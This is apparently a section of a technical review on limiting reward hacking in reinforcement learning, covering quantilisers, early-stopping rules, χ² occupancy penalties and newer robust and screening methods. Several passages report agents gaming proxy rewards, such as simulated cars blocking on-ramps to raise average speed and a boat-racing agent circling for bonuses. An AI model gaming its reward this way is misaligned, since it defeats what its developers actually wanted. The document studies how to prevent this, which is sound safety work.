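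All of these limits assume that C measures the harm that matters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. This is too dismissive of three of the four limits, which rule out some policies that a limit on mean cost would allow. But training to maximise reward under a constraint also favours policies whose harms C leaves out, so Goodhart's law can apply to the constraint itself.

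### Choosing at random from the best

If nobody can list the harms, another option is to optimise less. An agent whose only objective is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because that objective includes nothing about crashes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gave this example in *New paper* (2015), which announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

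Taylor's agent, called a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q.

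If the base distribution has an expected damage of 0.001 and the quantiliser picks at random from the top 1 per cent, its expected damage is at most 0.1. For example, suppose ten of 10,000 equally likely actions each do damage of 1, and the proxy ranks those ten highest. The quantiliser picks from the top 100 actions, so it chooses a harmful one a tenth of the time, while a maximiser always does.

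The bound applies only to the average cost and does not limit how much damage a single choice can do. If one action in 10,000 did damage of 10 and the rest did none, the base cost would again be 0.001. The quantiliser's expected cost could again reach 0.1, but now through a 1 per cent chance of damage of 10. By Markov's inequality, the chance of damage of at least 1 is never more than 10 per cent.

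A quantiliser's guarantee also weakens quickly over several choices. If an agent quantilises three choices separately with q = 1 per cent, a particular sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising once over whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the base distribution must then include good complete plans.

A quantiliser needs no information about where its proxy is wrong, but its base distribution must be safe on average. *When to use quantilization* suggests that human behaviour might qualify, because a teacher writing a reward may forget to mention some failures but should still remember the mistakes she often makes herself. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes quantilisation as giving up some capability for safety and calls the idea "just theoretical right now".

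Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used on language models, is a similar method used in practice. It makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the same bound holds with n in place of 1/q. They found that performance on the goal peaked and then declined, which is consistent with the bound because it allows the expected cost to grow in proportion to n.

### Stopping before the goal falls

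Early stopping limits how long optimisation continues. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop. They represent an agent's behaviour as a list of numbers, η, that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a list of the same length, and the expected return is the sum of the products of matching entries. The proxy and the goal are then two directions in the same space, and to use the rule, the developer must supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between them.

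Training at first moves roughly in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the edge of what the environment allows, it has to turn. If it now moves at an angle φ to the proxy, it may be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the goal, and beyond 90 degrees the goal falls. The rule is therefore to stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ · ‖U‖,

where ‖U‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise per unit of distance. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half this rate.

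Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ might start to fall.

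If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails and the result may be as bad as training without the rule. A developer who can occasionally pay for expert judgements of the goal could use them to estimate θ. Maier and colleagues also propose stopping early with a safety margin, or limiting what the network can represent, but they give no method for choosing the margin.

Like the quantiliser's bound, the stopping rule applies to an average. It protects the expected return on the goal, but a few episodes can still get worse while the rest improve.

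### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers can also penalise a policy for departing from one they trust. The usual KL penalty can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to it. They illustrate the problem with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars are trained to raise the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. If 90 cars travel at 60 km/h and ten don't move, the average speed is 54 km/h, which is higher than if all 100 travelled at 50 km/h.

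Cars in ordinary traffic hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a penalty for unusual situations should discourage this. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

J_U(π) − λ√χ²(μ, μ₀), with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

J_U is the expected return on the proxy. The occupancy μ is the share of time the new policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less, and μ₀ is the trusted policy's occupancy. The proxy's standard deviation σ and its correlation r with the goal are both measured under the trusted policy. The divergence χ² is the average of μ/μ₀ under the new policy, minus 1.

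Replacing KL with χ² penalises large increases in the probability of rare events much more heavily. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, extreme outputs added 15 to the average score at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 100 million and its square root is 10,000, so with λ = 0.2 the penalty would be 2,000. KL is so much smaller because it averages only the logarithm of μ/μ₀. A quantiliser is stricter than either because it caps that ratio for every action.

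The other change is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks much like the trusted one at any single step, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median return on the true goal over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

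| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy only | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. These figures use the best setting of λ for each method. Finding that setting requires the true goal, which a developer normally can't measure.

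### What newer tests found

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection to how Laidlaw and colleagues chose their settings. Their own method considers every possible goal whose correlation with the proxy is r under the trusted policy, and trains for the least favourable one:

maximise over π the minimum over V of J_V(π).

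Let g be the policy's gain on the proxy over the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The gain on the goal, also in standard deviations, is then at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For example, if r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the goal improves by at least 0.5. The corresponding bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r, or about 0.41. If χ² is 4, both bounds are negative, so neither guarantees any improvement.

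Across five environments, the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, and roughly comparable returns on the actual goal. The better worst-case returns are not surprising, since Liu and colleagues trained for them. Their comparison excludes trajectories that reached situations the trusted policy never visits, and they report the share of such situations separately. The worst-case return has no lower limit in those situations, so the excluded trajectories are the ones where a hidden flaw in the proxy could do the most harm.

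"Worst case" here refers to the goal, so the method guards against a poor proxy. It does not limit what happens in any one episode, because J_V is still an expected return.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a suitable penalty exists. Suppose the penalty is λ times a policy's divergence from a trusted policy, which has a proxy return of 0. The best policy has a return of 10 and a divergence of 5, and a policy that exploits a flaw has a return of 50 and a divergence of 10. The best policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 2 and beats the exploit only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ makes it score highest.

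The test covered four small grid games, with two kinds of divergence and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In nine of the 16 combinations, no λ worked in any of ten runs. This shows that a penalty strong enough to stop an exploit may also stop the agent from learning the best behaviour. Because the test compared three already trained policies, it doesn't show that penalties fail to prevent exploits. In the example, the exploit scores worse than the trusted policy whenever λ is above 5.

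Their alternative screens new experience before the agent learns from it. When an observed reward differs from what the agent predicted, the method runs two trial continuations of training, one with the new experience (π⁺) and one without it (π⁰). It then scores both with the agent's current estimate Ĵ of expected return, and keeps the experience only if

Ĵ(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁰).

In one game, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points for pushing the box down. An agent that already values upward movement predicts a lower return if it learns about the faulty cell, so the method discards that experience. If the predicted return Ĵ is within ε of the true expected return, accepting an experience can leave the agent at most 2ε worse off than discarding it. This bound applies to each accepted experience separately, so small losses could add up.

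The method did about as well as training on the true goal across the four grid games and three simulated robot tasks. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual on the robot tasks. But the screening made a clear difference in only two of the seven tasks, because freezing the reward estimate learned from early data worked equally well in the other five.

The method also needs early data that contain no exploits. In the box game, it did no better than ordinary training when it lacked such data. It would not help with a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, because an agent that has learned to value the bonuses would rate circling highly. And because Ĵ estimates an expected return, the method could accept an experience that makes one episode in 10,000 disastrous if it slightly improves the others.
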